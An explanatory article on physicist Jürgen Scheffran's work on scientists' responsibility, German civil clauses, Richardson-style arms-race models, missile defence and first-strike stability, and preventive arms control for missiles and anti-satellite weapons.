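# Jürgen Scheffran on autonomous weapons, drones and arms control of new technology

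## Scheffran's career and his case for scientists' responsibility

Jürgen Scheffran is a German physicist and geographer, best known for research on how climate change affects security and violent conflict. He became a professor at the University of Hamburg in 2009 and is now emeritus, according to the Toda Peace Institute's *Jürgen Scheffran* page. His work on weapons began earlier, with research on arms control in space in 1984, about seventeen years before he joined a climate research institute. He has written about missiles, nuclear disarmament and military technology ever since.

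A few terms recur throughout that work. Arms control means agreed limits on weapons, or on their testing, deployment or use, whether or not the parties also reduce their arsenals. Verification means checking whether the parties keep to such an agreement. Research or technology is dual use if it can serve both civilian and military purposes. An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons, with a human operator who decides on each attack. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A drone with software that plans its route and identifies possible targets is still an armed drone rather than an autonomous weapon if its operator makes each decision to strike.

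### From physics to climate security

Scheffran studied physics at the University of Marburg from 1976 to 1983. In 1983, NATO began stationing new medium-range missiles in West Germany and Ronald Reagan announced a missile defence programme that was to extend into space. According to his Universität Hamburg profile, *Prof. Dr. Jürgen Scheffran*, the Volkswagen Foundation funded his research on arms control from 1984 to 1988. He completed a doctorate in 1989 on modelling conflict and international security, the field his arms-race models belong to.

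By then he had joined IANUS, a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt in which natural scientists and others worked together on technology and security. He stayed until 1999, studying among other things how states might control missiles and other delivery systems. In 2000 he and the group received the Göttingen Peace Prize. He was also a consultant to the UN Department of Disarmament Affairs in 1991, on converting military resources to environmental protection, and in 2002 he wrote a study of arms control in space for the German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment.

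Scheffran moved to climate research gradually. From 2001 to 2004 he worked at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research while also taking part in a project called Moving Beyond Missile Defense. At the University of Illinois, from 2004 to 2009, he belonged to an arms control programme and helped to run a bioenergy centre. In August 2009 he came to Hamburg as professor for climate change and security, and he has headed the research group of that name, CLISEC, since that year. He continued to publish on the verification of nuclear disarmament, in 2010 and again in 2018. IFSH, a Hamburg institute for peace research and security policy, also lists him as a non-resident fellow on its page *Prof. Dr Jürgen Scheffran*.

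In a 2015 essay for FIfF-Kommunikation, the journal of a German association of computer scientists for peace, Scheffran traced present-day wars to interconnected causes, including scarce resources, a warming climate, inequality and the technology that states and groups use to project force. On that view, a researcher who studies conflict over water or land has reason to study weapons too, which explains why Scheffran kept working on both.

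### INES, INESAP and the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention

Scheffran did much of his work on disarmament in networks of scientists. The broadest is INES, the International Network of Engineers and Scientists for Global Responsibility, founded in Berlin in 1991. His documented involvement began in 2003, when he joined its council, and he has co-edited its newsletter since 2009.

Scheffran founded the International Network of Engineers and Scientists Against Proliferation (INESAP) in 1993 with Wolfgang Liebert and Martin Kalinowski, two other young German scientists, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *In the Spirit of Einstein*. About 50 scientists, engineers and other experts from 20 countries came to the first conference that August. The founders wanted nuclear disarmament as well as tighter rules against the spread of weapons and related technology. Scheffran edited the network's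 bulletin and helped organise its later conferences, including one on missile defence in Shanghai in 2003.

INESAP's most concrete product was a draft treaty, the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention. In 1995 a working group of Abolition 2000, an alliance of organisations against nuclear weapons, decided to write a model treaty. Scheffran recounts in *The NWC as a Process* that INESAP formed a drafting committee in 1996 with the lawyers' association IALANA and the physicians' association IPPNW, and that the committee met in New York and Darmstadt. The convention would ban developing, testing, making, keeping, transferring, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and would eliminate existing stocks in phases. It would give both states and individuals rights and duties. Scheffran thought its main merit was that it combined a comprehensive ban with a series of limited steps, two approaches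 that diplomats usually treat as rivals.

Costa Rica submitted the text to the UN Secretary-General in 1997 as a discussion draft, and IALANA, INESAP and IPPNW published a revised version in *Security and Survival* (1999). Scheffran was one of several drafters. For the book's next edition (Datan, Hill and colleagues, 2007), he was one of four principal authors. The convention remains a proposal by non-governmental organisations, and no state has taken on obligations under it.

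Since 1991 Scheffran has also been on the editorial board of *Wissenschaft und Frieden* ("Science and Peace"), a German journal in which he has published many of his shorter pieces on military technology. He has attended the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discuss disarmament, since 1992. In 1996 and 1997 he was deputy chair of FONAS, a German association of natural scientists who research disarmament.

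### Why scientists share responsibility

Scheffran's case begins with the dependence of weapons on research. In his section of Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues' *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025), a joint paper by some thirty scholars, he writes that scientific knowledge and technical know-how became "essential preconditions for weapons development". The history of nuclear weapons, rockets and radar supports this claim. But any one researcher's contribution may not be essential, since another group may do the work that researcher declines. Scheffran himself notes that a technology sold on the international market guarantees no one an advantage. The premise therefore supports shared responsibility among researchers better than it supports individual blame.

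He then argues that much research is dual use and that governments have deliberately made it so. During the Cold War, large military programmes were separate from civilian industry. Once budgets and public support shrank, armed forces turned to civilian laboratories and mass-market producers to save development costs. Recent robotics fits this account. Delivery vehicles and industrial robots use sensors, motion planning and object recognition almost identical to those in military systems, according to *Risiken und Chancen neuer Technologien* (2026), the chapter on new technologies in the Friedensgutachten, an annual report by German peace research institutes including IFSH.

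The category can cover nearly everything, and a duty that attaches to all of materials science and computing gives a researcher little guidance. Scheffran's answer is what he calls ambivalence analysis, which means finding the points where civilian and military development diverge and defining them by concrete parameters, as export controls do. This is plausible for a rocket, whose range and payload an inspector can measure, but much harder for software. The Friedensgutachten institutes think that controlling AI would mean controlling abstract functions instead of products, which they consider hardly practicable.

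The argument then depends on whether researchers can foresee military use. There is a reasonable case that they can, since they know their projects best. Brosius, Ossenkopf-Okada and Scheffran's *Militarisierung von Wissenschaft und Forschung* (2026) reports that Germany's national academy and its main research funder start their own procedure for risky research with the researchers for this reason. But researchers may not know how their work will be used. The Friedensgutachten institutes stress that many technologies are hard to judge at an early stage, and that well-meant work can create risks through side effects, diversion, espionage or theft. Another article in the same issue of FIfF-Kommunikation put the lead time from research to finished product at ten to fifteen years. In his own essay there, Scheffran writes that nobody can determine every eventuality in advance in complex technical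 systems, and that people can use a machine for purposes its designers never planned.

So scientists can foresee how their work will be used to varying degrees, and a scale in Brosius and colleagues helps to sort the cases. It runs from purely civilian or basic research, through possible and planned dual use, to research whose aims the military sets. Scientists need no special insight when the military sets the aims, because the contract states the purpose. In civilian or basic research, even an attentive scientist may only be able to guess. The paper's example is research on viruses, where basic work can also enable misuse.

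The co-authors also offer a practical test. If neither the funder nor an ethics committee restricts open publication of all results, the risk of one-sided military misuse is typically low. Publication prevents any single army from having exclusive knowledge, but armies can still use the results, so the test detects secrecy well but is poor at detecting military usefulness. The same paper describes how experts from the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, have taken what they needed from open civilian research.

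The duties attributed to scientists require different degrees of foresight. Scientists have a duty to assess their work even when they can foresee little, because uncertainty is itself a reason to look. To warn, a researcher needs at least a plausible route from the work to the harm. Refusing to take part requires more definite knowledge, which a scientist is likely to have only when a military use is planned or a military client is paying. Scheffran endorses all three duties in some form. He calls for technology assessment, counts whistleblowing among the ways to bring dangerous developments to public notice, and, with his co-authors, defends decisions of conscience against taking part in war research.

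Scientists differ on how far refusal should go. Brosius and colleagues describe three positions, all of which they consider possible under the German constitution. Some scientists reject all military projects except those that clearly serve disarmament. Others accept purely defensive work, and a third group accepts force in defence of wider national interests. The second position depends on distinguishing defensive weapons from offensive ones. A contributor to DUZ Magazin (2022), a German higher-education magazine, rejected that distinction outright, arguing that no weapon is "only for defence" because an enemy can capture arsenals together with their digital controls. But the risk of capture hardly means that an air-defence missile and a bomber pose the same threat to a neighbour. In a jointly written section of their paper, Altmann and colleagues draw a line that is easier to apply, between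 helping to make or test weapons and helping to verify disarmament.

### Civil clauses as the practical case

Scientists who refuse military work also risk their funding and jobs. Outside grants make up about 28 per cent of German universities' funding, according to Brosius and colleagues, and the jobs these grants pay for are usually temporary. FONAS has warned that without institutional rules, individuals would bear the whole ethical burden, while funding and career incentives favour military topics. Civil clauses (*Zivilklauseln*), which commit a university or research institute to work only for civilian or peaceful purposes, are meant to shift some of that burden. About 70 exist in Germany. Altmann and colleagues trace the first to the Technical University of Berlin in 1946, where the occupying powers banned military research after the university's part in developing the V2 rocket. Scheffran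 and his 2026 co-authors identify a much older precursor, at Kiel in 1665, so the count depends on what one accepts as a clause.

The clauses vary widely in wording and effect. Some only commit the institution to peace and international understanding, without saying what this means in practice. Others forbid direct military research. This is the simplest rule to apply and avoids secrecy, but it misses basic research with military potential. The clause at the Technical University of Darmstadt has no such ban but requires an ethical review of possible military uses, which takes more work but better addresses the problem of civilian research with military potential. Germany has 122 ethics committees for security-relevant research, which can give a clause practical force by using it as a standard for their advice. Scheffran writes that clauses cannot rule out the military relevance of civilian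 research, but they can raise the barriers to military work and strengthen peaceful alternatives.

One objection is based on academic freedom, which the German constitution guarantees. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, holds that universities may restrict this freedom only in individual cases, and that a general ban on cooperation shows deep distrust of the Bundeswehr. Brosius and colleagues reply that military funding also threatens academic freedom, through secrecy, publication bans and influence over topics. Both points can be true, but the reply is a better defence of a clause that prompts review and leaves the decision with the researcher than of a flat prohibition, which would also bind a scientist who has thought the matter through and wants to contribute to defence.

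Russia's invasion of Ukraine has given the critics a more urgent argument. The German Science Council, which advises the federal and state governments, concluded in 2025 that the existing defence research institutions could not deliver quickly enough, and recommended involving universities. In April 2026 the national association of university rectors supported closer links between civilian and military structures, provided universities keep their autonomy. It had defended a strict separation in 2024.

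In reply, Brosius and colleagues doubt that Russia is able to attack Germany at all. Their evidence is thin. Part of it is a blog post about what an American intelligence assessment leaves out, and they concede a possible danger to the Baltic states. Their better reply does not depend on the size of the threat. They argue that necessary military research can go to the Bundeswehr's own universities, to industry or to contract institutes such as those of the Fraunhofer Society, where secrecy does less damage to teaching and international cooperation. If those places are too slow, they say, the government should fix them. This concedes that some defence research is legitimate, so the dispute is largely about where it should happen.

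Bavaria banned civil clauses in 2024 and pressed universities to cooperate with the Bundeswehr. Brosius and colleagues report that in March 2026 the state's constitutional court upheld the ban but struck down the duty to cooperate. The Friedensgutachten institutes call both kinds of compulsion counterproductive. They consider civil clauses mainly symbolic, because the clauses remind scientists of their responsibility for peace but cannot override academic freedom, which also protects researchers from being forced into military work.

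The institutes agree with Scheffran on this much but disagree about what should come next. He and his co-authors want to extend civil clauses, with clearer peaceful aims and more review of dual use in every field. The institutes think this would not be enough, because in many fields nobody can draw the line between civilian and military use. They consider the call for universities to do more defence research "not without reason" in the present world situation, and would focus on protecting sensitive results from theft and misuse.

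## How arms races and strategic stability can be modelled

In his 1989 doctoral thesis, Scheffran examined two ways out of nuclear deterrence: Reagan's proposal for missile defence and Mikhail Gorbachev's for disarmament. To compare them, he needed a way to judge whether each would make the superpower confrontation more or less dangerous.

Analysts usually do this with the concept of strategic stability, which combines crisis stability, where no side gains by striking first, and arms-race stability, where no side gains by building more weapons. Glasser, in *Nuclear pre-emption and crisis stability, 1985-1990*, describes a lack of crisis stability as the existence of incentives to strike first in a crisis. Usage varies, and Dodge (2021) urged the United States to decide what it meant by stability in deterrence before discussing it with Russia.

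Two countries can have arms race stability without crisis stability, or the reverse. If each keeps 100 missiles in silos that its rival could destroy, and builds no more, they are not in an arms race, but both have a reason to fire first in a crisis. If both keep adding submarines that nobody can find, they are in an arms race, but neither would gain from a first strike.

### Richardson's equations

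Most mathematical work on arms races starts from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who also pioneered numerical weather forecasting. He began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. The economist Ron Smith sets out the standard version in Gleditsch's *Lewis Fry Richardson* (2020), a collection of essays to which Scheffran also contributed:

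dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt is the rate at which the first country's level changes. The term ky is its reaction to the rival's arms, and k is its defence coefficient. The term −ax is fatigue, the slowing effect of a country's own military burden on further arming. The constant g is grievance, which leads a country to arm even against an unarmed rival. The second country has its own coefficients l, b and h.

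The two sides are in balance when both rates of change are zero. The balance is stable if a small disturbance dies away and unstable if it grows. According to Scheffran's chapter, the arms race escalates if the product of the defence coefficients, kl, exceeds the product of the fatigue coefficients, ab, so a stable balance requires ab > kl. Grievances affect where the balance lies but not whether it is stable.

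An example with invented numbers, in which both countries have a = 1 and g = 10, shows the effect of k. If k = 0.5, they settle at 20 units of arms each, since 0.5 × 20 − 20 + 10 = 0. If k = 0.9, they settle at 100. Once k exceeds 1, their arms grow without limit, and by more each year. A technology that makes each side react more strongly to the other can therefore start an unlimited build-up even if neither has become more hostile. Disturbances fade more slowly as k approaches 1, which gives a warning. Half of any disturbance disappears in about 1.4 years at k = 0.5, but this takes about seven years at k = 0.9.

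A stable balance can still be heavily armed. Scheffran writes that stability favours disarmament, but this holds only for countries that already have more weapons than the balance requires. With k = 0.9, two countries that start at 20 will arm until they reach 100.

Smith notes that three countries may be unstable together even if every pair of them is stable. Suppose that the fatigue coefficient a is still 1 and each country reacts to each of its rivals with a coefficient of 0.6. Any two of them alone would stabilise, but all three together would escalate, because each country's combined reaction to its two rivals is 1.2, which exceeds its fatigue of 1.

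These models are not a theory of war, because their equations don't include a decision to attack. Richardson thought runaway arms growth could end in war, but a critic replied that bankruptcy was the more natural reading. Richardson's own historical survey gave his view little support, since historians mentioned arms races for only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. The political scientist Paul Diehl, reviewing later research in the same collection, finds a loose consensus that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances. Scholars still dispute whether arms races cause wars or are only a symptom of the hostility that does.

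### Security, cost and cooperation in Scheffran's models

People who stop to think may still behave according to Richardson's equations, which he described as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". *Nash Equilibrium Strategies for the Problem of Armament Race and Control* treats an arms race as a game in which each country minimises its costs, given what the other does. If those costs rise with the square of the quantities involved, the best strategies have the same structure as Richardson's equations. The coefficients then follow from each side's goals and costs.

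Scheffran's models also start from goals and costs. Jathe, Krabs and Scheffran's *Control and game theoretical treatment of a cost-security model for disarmament* (1997), which he wrote with two mathematicians, analyses disarmament using game theory and control theory, the study of how to steer a system towards a target. His more general framework, the VCX model, grew out of the thesis. Each agent has capabilities, K, and invests part of them, C, in actions that change its environment, X. It then compares the resulting value, V, with its goal, V*, and adjusts its spending and priorities in the next round.

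The central quantity is the efficiency of an action, f = v/c, where v is the value an agent gets from one unit of change in the environment and c is the cost of producing that unit. Efficiency is negative when the action does harm. Scheffran arranges the efficiencies of each agent's actions, for itself and for the others, in a matrix. He writes that, as a general rule, the interaction is stable if the positive effects exceed the negative ones, and he presents this as a generalisation of Richardson's condition.

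In a simplified example of this rule, again with invented figures, two countries each want a security level of 10, and each unit of spending buys the spender 0.5 units of security. If the spending does not affect the neighbour, both reach their goal by spending 20. If every unit also takes 0.4 from the neighbour's security, each must spend 100 to reach the same level. If every unit takes 0.5 or more, no amount of spending lets both reach it. But if they choose measures that add 0.1 to the neighbour's security, such as shared early warning, each needs to spend only about 17.

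Richardson's equations have fixed coefficients that determine how an arms race develops. Scheffran's main addition is to let agents alter these coefficients by changing their priorities, negotiating, or pooling resources in a coalition. Richardson had moved in this direction when he redefined his variable as threat minus cooperation and used trade to measure cooperation, but he doubted that trade could do enough. He estimated that stopping the arms race of the 1930s would have required trade to grow two and a half times as fast as it had fallen in the Depression.

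Scheffran also drops the assumption that each side knows the other's arsenal and reacts at once. He argues that governments have limited information and arm against the worst case. In his thesis, he simulated a shift from worst-case to best-case perceptions and from hostile to friendly attitudes. Beyond a tipping point, the simulation became erratic and then led to nuclear disarmament.

Even Richardson's equations can have a tipping point like this. Let a = 1 and k = 1.5, so that both sides react strongly, but replace grievance with goodwill by setting g = −10. The equations then have an unstable equilibrium at 20 for each side. If both sides start at 21, they arm without limit, and if both start at 19, they disarm completely. The strong reactions that drive an arms race can also drive its reversal, which is an argument for early and visible restraint. Scheffran (2025) still uses this idea,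 in a model with two stable states, to study how societies under climate stress move between conflict and cooperation.

The Cold War ended shortly after Scheffran finished the thesis, and he mentions the two events together. The timing is suggestive but only weakly confirms the simulation's result. He built the change of attitudes into the simulation, so the result cannot explain why Gorbachev's attitudes changed, and the nuclear powers have never disarmed completely.

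Several physicists in the 1980s were interested in the kind of erratic behaviour Scheffran found. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until nobody can predict the system's course, even though it follows fixed rules. Scheffran reports that Alvin Saperstein and Gottfried Mayer-Kress found a chaotic transition from offence to defence when they simulated Reagan's programme with sharply higher production rates. Siegfried Grossmann and Mayer-Kress traced chaos in such models to delayed information, hectic responses and overshooting. They considered instability the real danger and warned against equating chaos with war, since spending can fluctuate unpredictably and still stay within limits.

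### Missile defence and the first strike

Although missile defence only destroys incoming weapons, it can weaken deterrence, because some of those weapons may be the retaliation that deters an attack. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack would leave the victim with 200. The table uses made-up numbers to illustrate how many warheads would reach a country with different defences.

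| The country's defence | If it strikes first and faces 200 survivors | If its rival strikes first with all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 1,000 |
| Stops 90 per cent | 20 | 100 |
| 180 interceptors, each stopping one warhead | 20 | 820 |

With the 90 per cent defence, striking first reduces the damage to a fifth, as it does with no defence. But a government that would never accept being hit by 200 warheads might risk 20. A defence with a limited stock of interceptors creates a much stronger incentive to strike first, because it helps little against a full attack but a great deal once a country has destroyed most of its enemy's missiles. If both sides have such defences, each has reason to fear that the other will strike first if it waits.

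The defence also gives the rival a reason to build more warheads. If the same share survived a first strike and the defence still stopped 90 per cent of those, the rival would need 10,000 warheads instead of 1,000 to get 200 through, as it could without the defence. Protecting its missiles better would be cheaper and less threatening, but even if all 1,000 warheads survived, only 100 would get through.

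In a more detailed analysis of the superpowers, *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler also concluded that a nationwide defence on either side would generally erode first-strike stability. They thought a small defence against accidental launches or attacks by third countries might be safe, but the first phase of the planned American deployment seemed to exceed that level.

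Decades later, missile defence still falls well short of 90 per cent. *Missile Defense and the Offense-Defense Relationship*, a 2021 Deep Cuts working paper, judges it ineffective against the major powers' strategic forces but destabilising in the long term. Scheffran's point about worst-case assumptions helps explain how an ineffective defence can be destabilising. A missile built today has to work for decades, so planners arm against the defence they fear their rival may have by then.

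*Nuclear Deterrence, Strategic Stability, Missile Defense* (2023), an article in the journal Russia in Global Affairs, rejects the label "destabilizing". It objects to the massive nuclear exchange that analysts take as their baseline, and it emphasises self-deterrence, in which fear of the consequences can restrain even an aggressor who is certain of military success. This is a serious objection to the arithmetic above, because twenty warheads could still destroy twenty cities, and no leader could be sure that an untested defence would stop the other 180. It answers the worry about arms races less well, because the rival may build more weapons even if nobody seriously considers a first strike.

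### Measuring the coefficients

Scheffran writes that Richardson's model reduces a country to a single variable and treats the state as a black box whose decisions are hidden in the budget. Military spending is a poor direct measure of security, and the model leaves out doctrines and perceptions. He also notes that an arms race need not lead to war if both sides want to avoid it. In his view, the model can still identify the basic variables and relationships. He says his own framework may improve understanding and forecasting.

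The coefficients are the weakest point in practice. Smith explains that the coefficient a could stand for fatigue, the speed at which a country adjusts to a desired level of arms, or bureaucratic inertia. The equation is the same in each case, so an estimate of a cannot show which of these it measures. Researchers must also choose a measure of arms, an exchange rate and a time lag, and they can keep changing these until the results confirm what they already believed. Smith finds limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan fitted better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

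Scheffran's model addresses several of the theoretical criticisms, since it allows for many agents, decision rules and changes of course. But it makes measurement harder, because an analyst can look up a defence budget but has to infer from a government's behaviour how much it values a given change in its security.

A deeper objection is that countries may hardly react to each other. The German peace researcher Dieter Senghaas called the action-reaction scheme "highly dubious, if not completely false" and attributed armament to the internal demands of national weapons policy. In *Understanding the Arms Race*, Gray (1982) denied that the Soviet-American rivalry was an arms race and dismissed the popular arms race model as mindless and mechanistic. Scheffran accepts that competing domestic interests and bureaucracies also drive the build-up. The data often cannot settle the matter. Richardson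 took the exponential growth of military spending before 1914 as support for his equations, but two military-industrial complexes growing independently could produce the same curve.

### Is there an AI arms race?

The now common phrase "AI arms race" has the same problem. Carlo Diehl and Daniel Lambach (2022), in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?*, define an arms race as a mutually accelerating contest between states for superiority in military equipment, and argue that the general competition over AI does not fit. AI is a component of weapons, not a weapon itself. Military spending on it was far too low to amount to a spiral, and private companies were doing most of the research for civilian purposes.

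Richardson's equations would be hard to apply to such a competition, because x and y have no obvious unit and investment that grows because companies expect profits could easily be mistaken for a reaction to a foreign rival. Diehl and Lambach still accept, following the security analyst Paul Scharre, that military AI can create a security dilemma, in which uncertainty about a rival drives defence efforts that leave nobody safer. Scheffran's framework suits this case better than Richardson's, because it can include companies as agents and does not require them to have hostile aims.

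The authors allow two exceptions. The first is a superintelligent system, which could upset the nuclear balance and start a real arms race. They considered this a distant prospect in 2022, but AI has advanced so quickly since then that the exception deserves more weight than they gave it. The second is autonomous weapons, which are weapons in the ordinary sense and which states can build in response to each other. The arms-race model is at least a reasonable starting point for these weapons, although a count of machines would miss differences in their software.

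## Preventive arms control: limiting weapons before they are deployed

In preventive arms control, states agree to limit a military technology before anyone deploys it, where possible during research, development or testing. The idea grew out of disappointment with Cold War diplomacy. Negotiations usually lagged behind weapons programmes, and governments made up for a limit on one weapon by turning to others that the treaty did not cover. Petermann, Socher and Wennrich (1997), in *Präventive Rüstungskontrolle bei Neuen Technologien*, a study for the German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment, also argue that prevention saves the cost of building a weapon and later dismantling it.

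Missiles are a useful example of how preventive arms control differs from related policies. Disarmament removes missiles that armies already have. Non-proliferation aims to keep more countries from getting them, and export controls help by restricting sales of missiles, parts and know-how. A preventive limit, such as a ban on test flights, also applies to countries that already own missiles, and stops the next type before it enters service. These categories overlap. In *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control*, the Dortmund physicist Altmann (2026) counts the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 among the agreements with preventive elements.

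Scheffran found export controls inadequate on their own. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier countries, grew from 7 members in 1987 to 33 and stopped or delayed some missile programmes. But in *Moving Beyond Missile Defence*, Scheffran (2001) objected that the regime was not a binding treaty, had no means of verification and did not restrict existing arsenals.

### Who developed the concept

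Several German research groups developed the concept during the 1990s. In 1993 the Bundestag asked its technology-assessment office to study how politicians could judge new military technology early. The office commissioned reports from seven institutions, including peace research institutes in Hamburg and Frankfurt, a Fraunhofer institute, and Scheffran's group, IANUS. In their foreword, Petermann and colleagues thank Altmann and the peace researcher Harald Müller for detailed comments but do not mention Scheffran.

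Jürgen Altmann has done more than Scheffran to develop preventive arms control as a method. The German federal government resumed funding for peace research after the 1998 election, and Altmann recounts in *Germany* that five of the first projects were joint ones on the subject. They lasted little more than a year. His book on military nanotechnology, which TU Dortmund says he wrote in the context of such projects, proposes limits on the technology's most problematic uses.

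Scheffran helped lead FONAS, the association in which these groups cooperated. In February 2001 he gave a paper on missile defence, stability and preventive arms control at a workshop in Berlin. His clearest contribution is applying preventive arms control to missiles and space weapons.

### How an assessment works

Altmann describes four steps for preventive arms control. Scientists first study the technology's properties, how the weapon's effect would spread and what it would do to a target. They then consider how armed forces would probably use it, including unusual uses and collateral damage. Next they judge the results against a set of criteria. If the technology fails even one, they look for possible limits, work out how to verify them and decide how far the limits must cover civilian uses.

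Petermann and colleagues propose six criteria for assessing a technology: whether it endangers arms control treaties or confidence between states, weakens stability, starts a race for better weapons, conflicts with humanitarian law, is likely to spread to more countries, or involves dual use in research and development. Altmann adds the technology's usefulness for weapons of mass destruction and its dangers to people, society and the environment.

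Requiring a weapon to fail only one criterion sets a low threshold. Almost any weapon that gives an army an advantage will make rivals respond, so a strict assessor could fail nearly all of them. The criteria are more useful for identifying what is wrong with a weapon than for choosing which weapons most deserve diplomats' time. They can also conflict. A more accurate missile may kill fewer bystanders but make a surprise attack on an enemy's silos more tempting. Altmann's ranking of arms control goals would settle this case, because it puts preventing war ahead of limiting its damage or saving money.

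Assessors also have to start before anyone knows what the technology will become. Petermann and colleagues concede that watching a field continuously reveals trends but gives politicians an uncertain basis for decisions. This uncertainty is a good reason not to permanently ban research that may come to nothing, but a weaker reason to reject a moratorium, which states can lift if the danger does not appear. If states wait for certainty, armies may already have built their plans around the weapon.

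### The stage at which a limit acts

States can restrict a weapon during research, development, testing, production, deployment or use, Scheffran writes in his chapter of *Safeguarding Space for All* (2005), a conference report from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. He examined most of these stages for ballistic missiles in his 2001 article.

| Stage | What others could check | Main difficulty |
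|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Suspected sites and former military laboratories | Civilian rocket research uses much the same technology |
| Testing | Heat, flight paths and radio signals | Simple missiles need little testing |
| Production | Traffic in and out of assembly plants | Hidden stores |
| Deployment | Silos, vehicles and missiles in the open | Concealed missiles |

Scheffran's two texts seem to disagree about when limits are easiest to verify, but they can both be right if that point is the start of testing. In 2001 he called dual use the biggest verification problem at the research stage, which suggests that early limits are hard to check. In 2005 he wrote that verification becomes more expensive and less reliable as development and testing advance. Before the first tests, inspectors find little that a civilian laboratory would not also have. The tests themselves are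 hard to hide, but after a successful series a government can build and hide weapons that it knows will work.

Military research is difficult to separate from civilian research. Petermann and colleagues judged nearly all civilian technologies to be militarily relevant, and they wanted any regulation to respect companies' trade secrets. A test ban also avoids much of this difficulty because it does not restrict laboratory work.

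Some difficulty remains because a rocket that launches satellites is much like a ballistic missile. Scheffran proposes that inspectors check payloads before launch, using X-ray equipment or radiation detectors that need not reveal commercial secrets. Differences in trajectory, guidance and re-entry would provide further evidence.

In the 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, states banned a weapon before armies had deployed it on any scale. The protocol belongs to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states have also discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. It forbids the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It does not forbid their development or production, and it has no verification system. It also exempts blindness that other military lasers cause incidentally.

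States acted early on blinding laser weapons, but the protocol they agreed bans only use and transfer. Altmann lists it alongside the biological and chemical weapons conventions, which also ban development. The narrower ban was probably easier to accept, because armies could keep lasers that measure distances or guide bombs. But a country could still develop a blinding laser in secret and have it ready for a war.

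### Scheffran's alternative to missile defence

In the 2001 article, Scheffran rejected the assumptions behind American missile defence plans that politics cannot stop missiles from spreading and that defences can be effective. He thought technical difficulties left time for diplomacy, and predicted that George W. Bush would have no working defence to deploy in his first term. The United States placed its first interceptors in Alaska in 2004, although critics doubted they would work.

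His programme began with launch notifications and a code of conduct. States would then stop developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles while they negotiated disarmament. This "missile freeze" could also cover defensive missiles. He suggested missile-free zones in Latin America and Africa, which already had nuclear-weapon-free zones. The long-term goal was to eliminate ballistic missiles, as the Federation of American Scientists had proposed in a 1992 draft treaty.

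A freeze is unfair because countries with tested missiles keep them, while others are not allowed to catch up. Scheffran therefore wanted the freeze to be temporary and argued for a norm that would give all countries equal rights. But if the disarmament talks stall, the freeze maintains the kind of inequality he criticised in export controls. States have mainly taken the modest steps. In 2002 many of them adopted the Hague Code of Conduct, which provides for launch notifications but bans no missiles.

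Scheffran also wanted to strengthen the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited US and Soviet missile defences. Drawing on proposals by John Pike, he suggested measurable limits on the altitude, distance and speed of interceptor tests, and on the brightness of lasers and the size of mirrors. The United States left the treaty in June 2002. That month, in *Raketenabwehr und Weltraumkrieg*, Scheffran (2002) argued that the US Space Command was trying to use many missile defence technologies for war in space. He called for stronger missile controls and a ban on space weapons.

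### An anti-satellite test ban, step by step

When a satellite fails, its owner may not know whether the cause was a faulty part, jamming, debris or an attack. In a crisis, a government could mistake an accident for the start of a war. Scheffran counted more than 8,000 man-made objects larger than 10 centimetres in orbit in 2005, of which about 7 per cent were working satellites.

Some of Scheffran's remedies need no treaty. Owners can harden satellites against radiation, spread important functions over several of them and keep replacements ready. Onboard sensors can help establish why a satellite failed. He also lists the ability to shoot back, which fits badly with the other measures because a satellite armed for defence can also be used to attack first.

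Other measures require agreement. States could set up a crisis hotline, give notice of launches, and agree on speed limits and minimum distances around satellites. They could also ban weapons above an altitude set somewhere between 500 and 5,000 kilometres. This would protect the high orbits used for navigation, communication and early warning. Scheffran acknowledged that countries could still develop weapons in low orbits and later extend them to higher ones.

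Scheffran considered a test moratorium for space weapons important because it would stop development early and make verification easier. His chapter contains most of what Altmann's four steps require for a ban on testing anti-satellite weapons, although Scheffran did not work through the steps.

Theresa Hitchens explains in the same UNIDIR volume that objects in low orbits travel at about 10 kilometres a second, so even tiny fragments can do damage. A weapon that destroys a satellite by collision leaves debris that endangers other satellites, including the attacker's own. Lasers can damage satellites without a collision.

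In a war, the likely targets would be satellites for early warning, reconnaissance, communication and navigation. Assessors also have to consider less obvious weapons, such as small satellites that can approach others to repair or refuel them. Jeffrey Lewis warned at the conference that these could also attack other satellites in secret.

Anti-satellite weapons fail several of the criteria. They threaten stability, because an attack on early-warning satellites would strongly suggest a larger attack was coming. They also threaten existing agreements, since the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to verify arms control and had promised not to interfere with them. Debris would endanger astronauts and pollute useful orbits. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans only weapons of mass destruction from orbit, so it does not solve the problem.

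The last step is to design the limit. States would stop testing weapons against satellites and agree on minimum distances for repair satellites, so that civilian work could continue but an unauthorised close approach would arouse suspicion. Early-warning satellites would detect launches, radars and telescopes would track objects in orbit, and inspectors would examine payloads on the ground. In 2005 the American tracking network had 25 sites and catalogued objects larger than 10 centimetres. Scheffran suggested 10 centimetres as a possible minimum size for satellites, which would exclude those too small for the network to track.

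Such a ban would leave gaps, because long-range missiles and missile-defence interceptors can threaten satellites even if nobody tests them for that purpose, and beam weapons need different methods of verification. Scheffran replied in 2001 that the remaining risk would be no higher than without controls. His argument is convincing only if countries keep protecting their satellites instead of relying on the ban, so his combination of measures matters.

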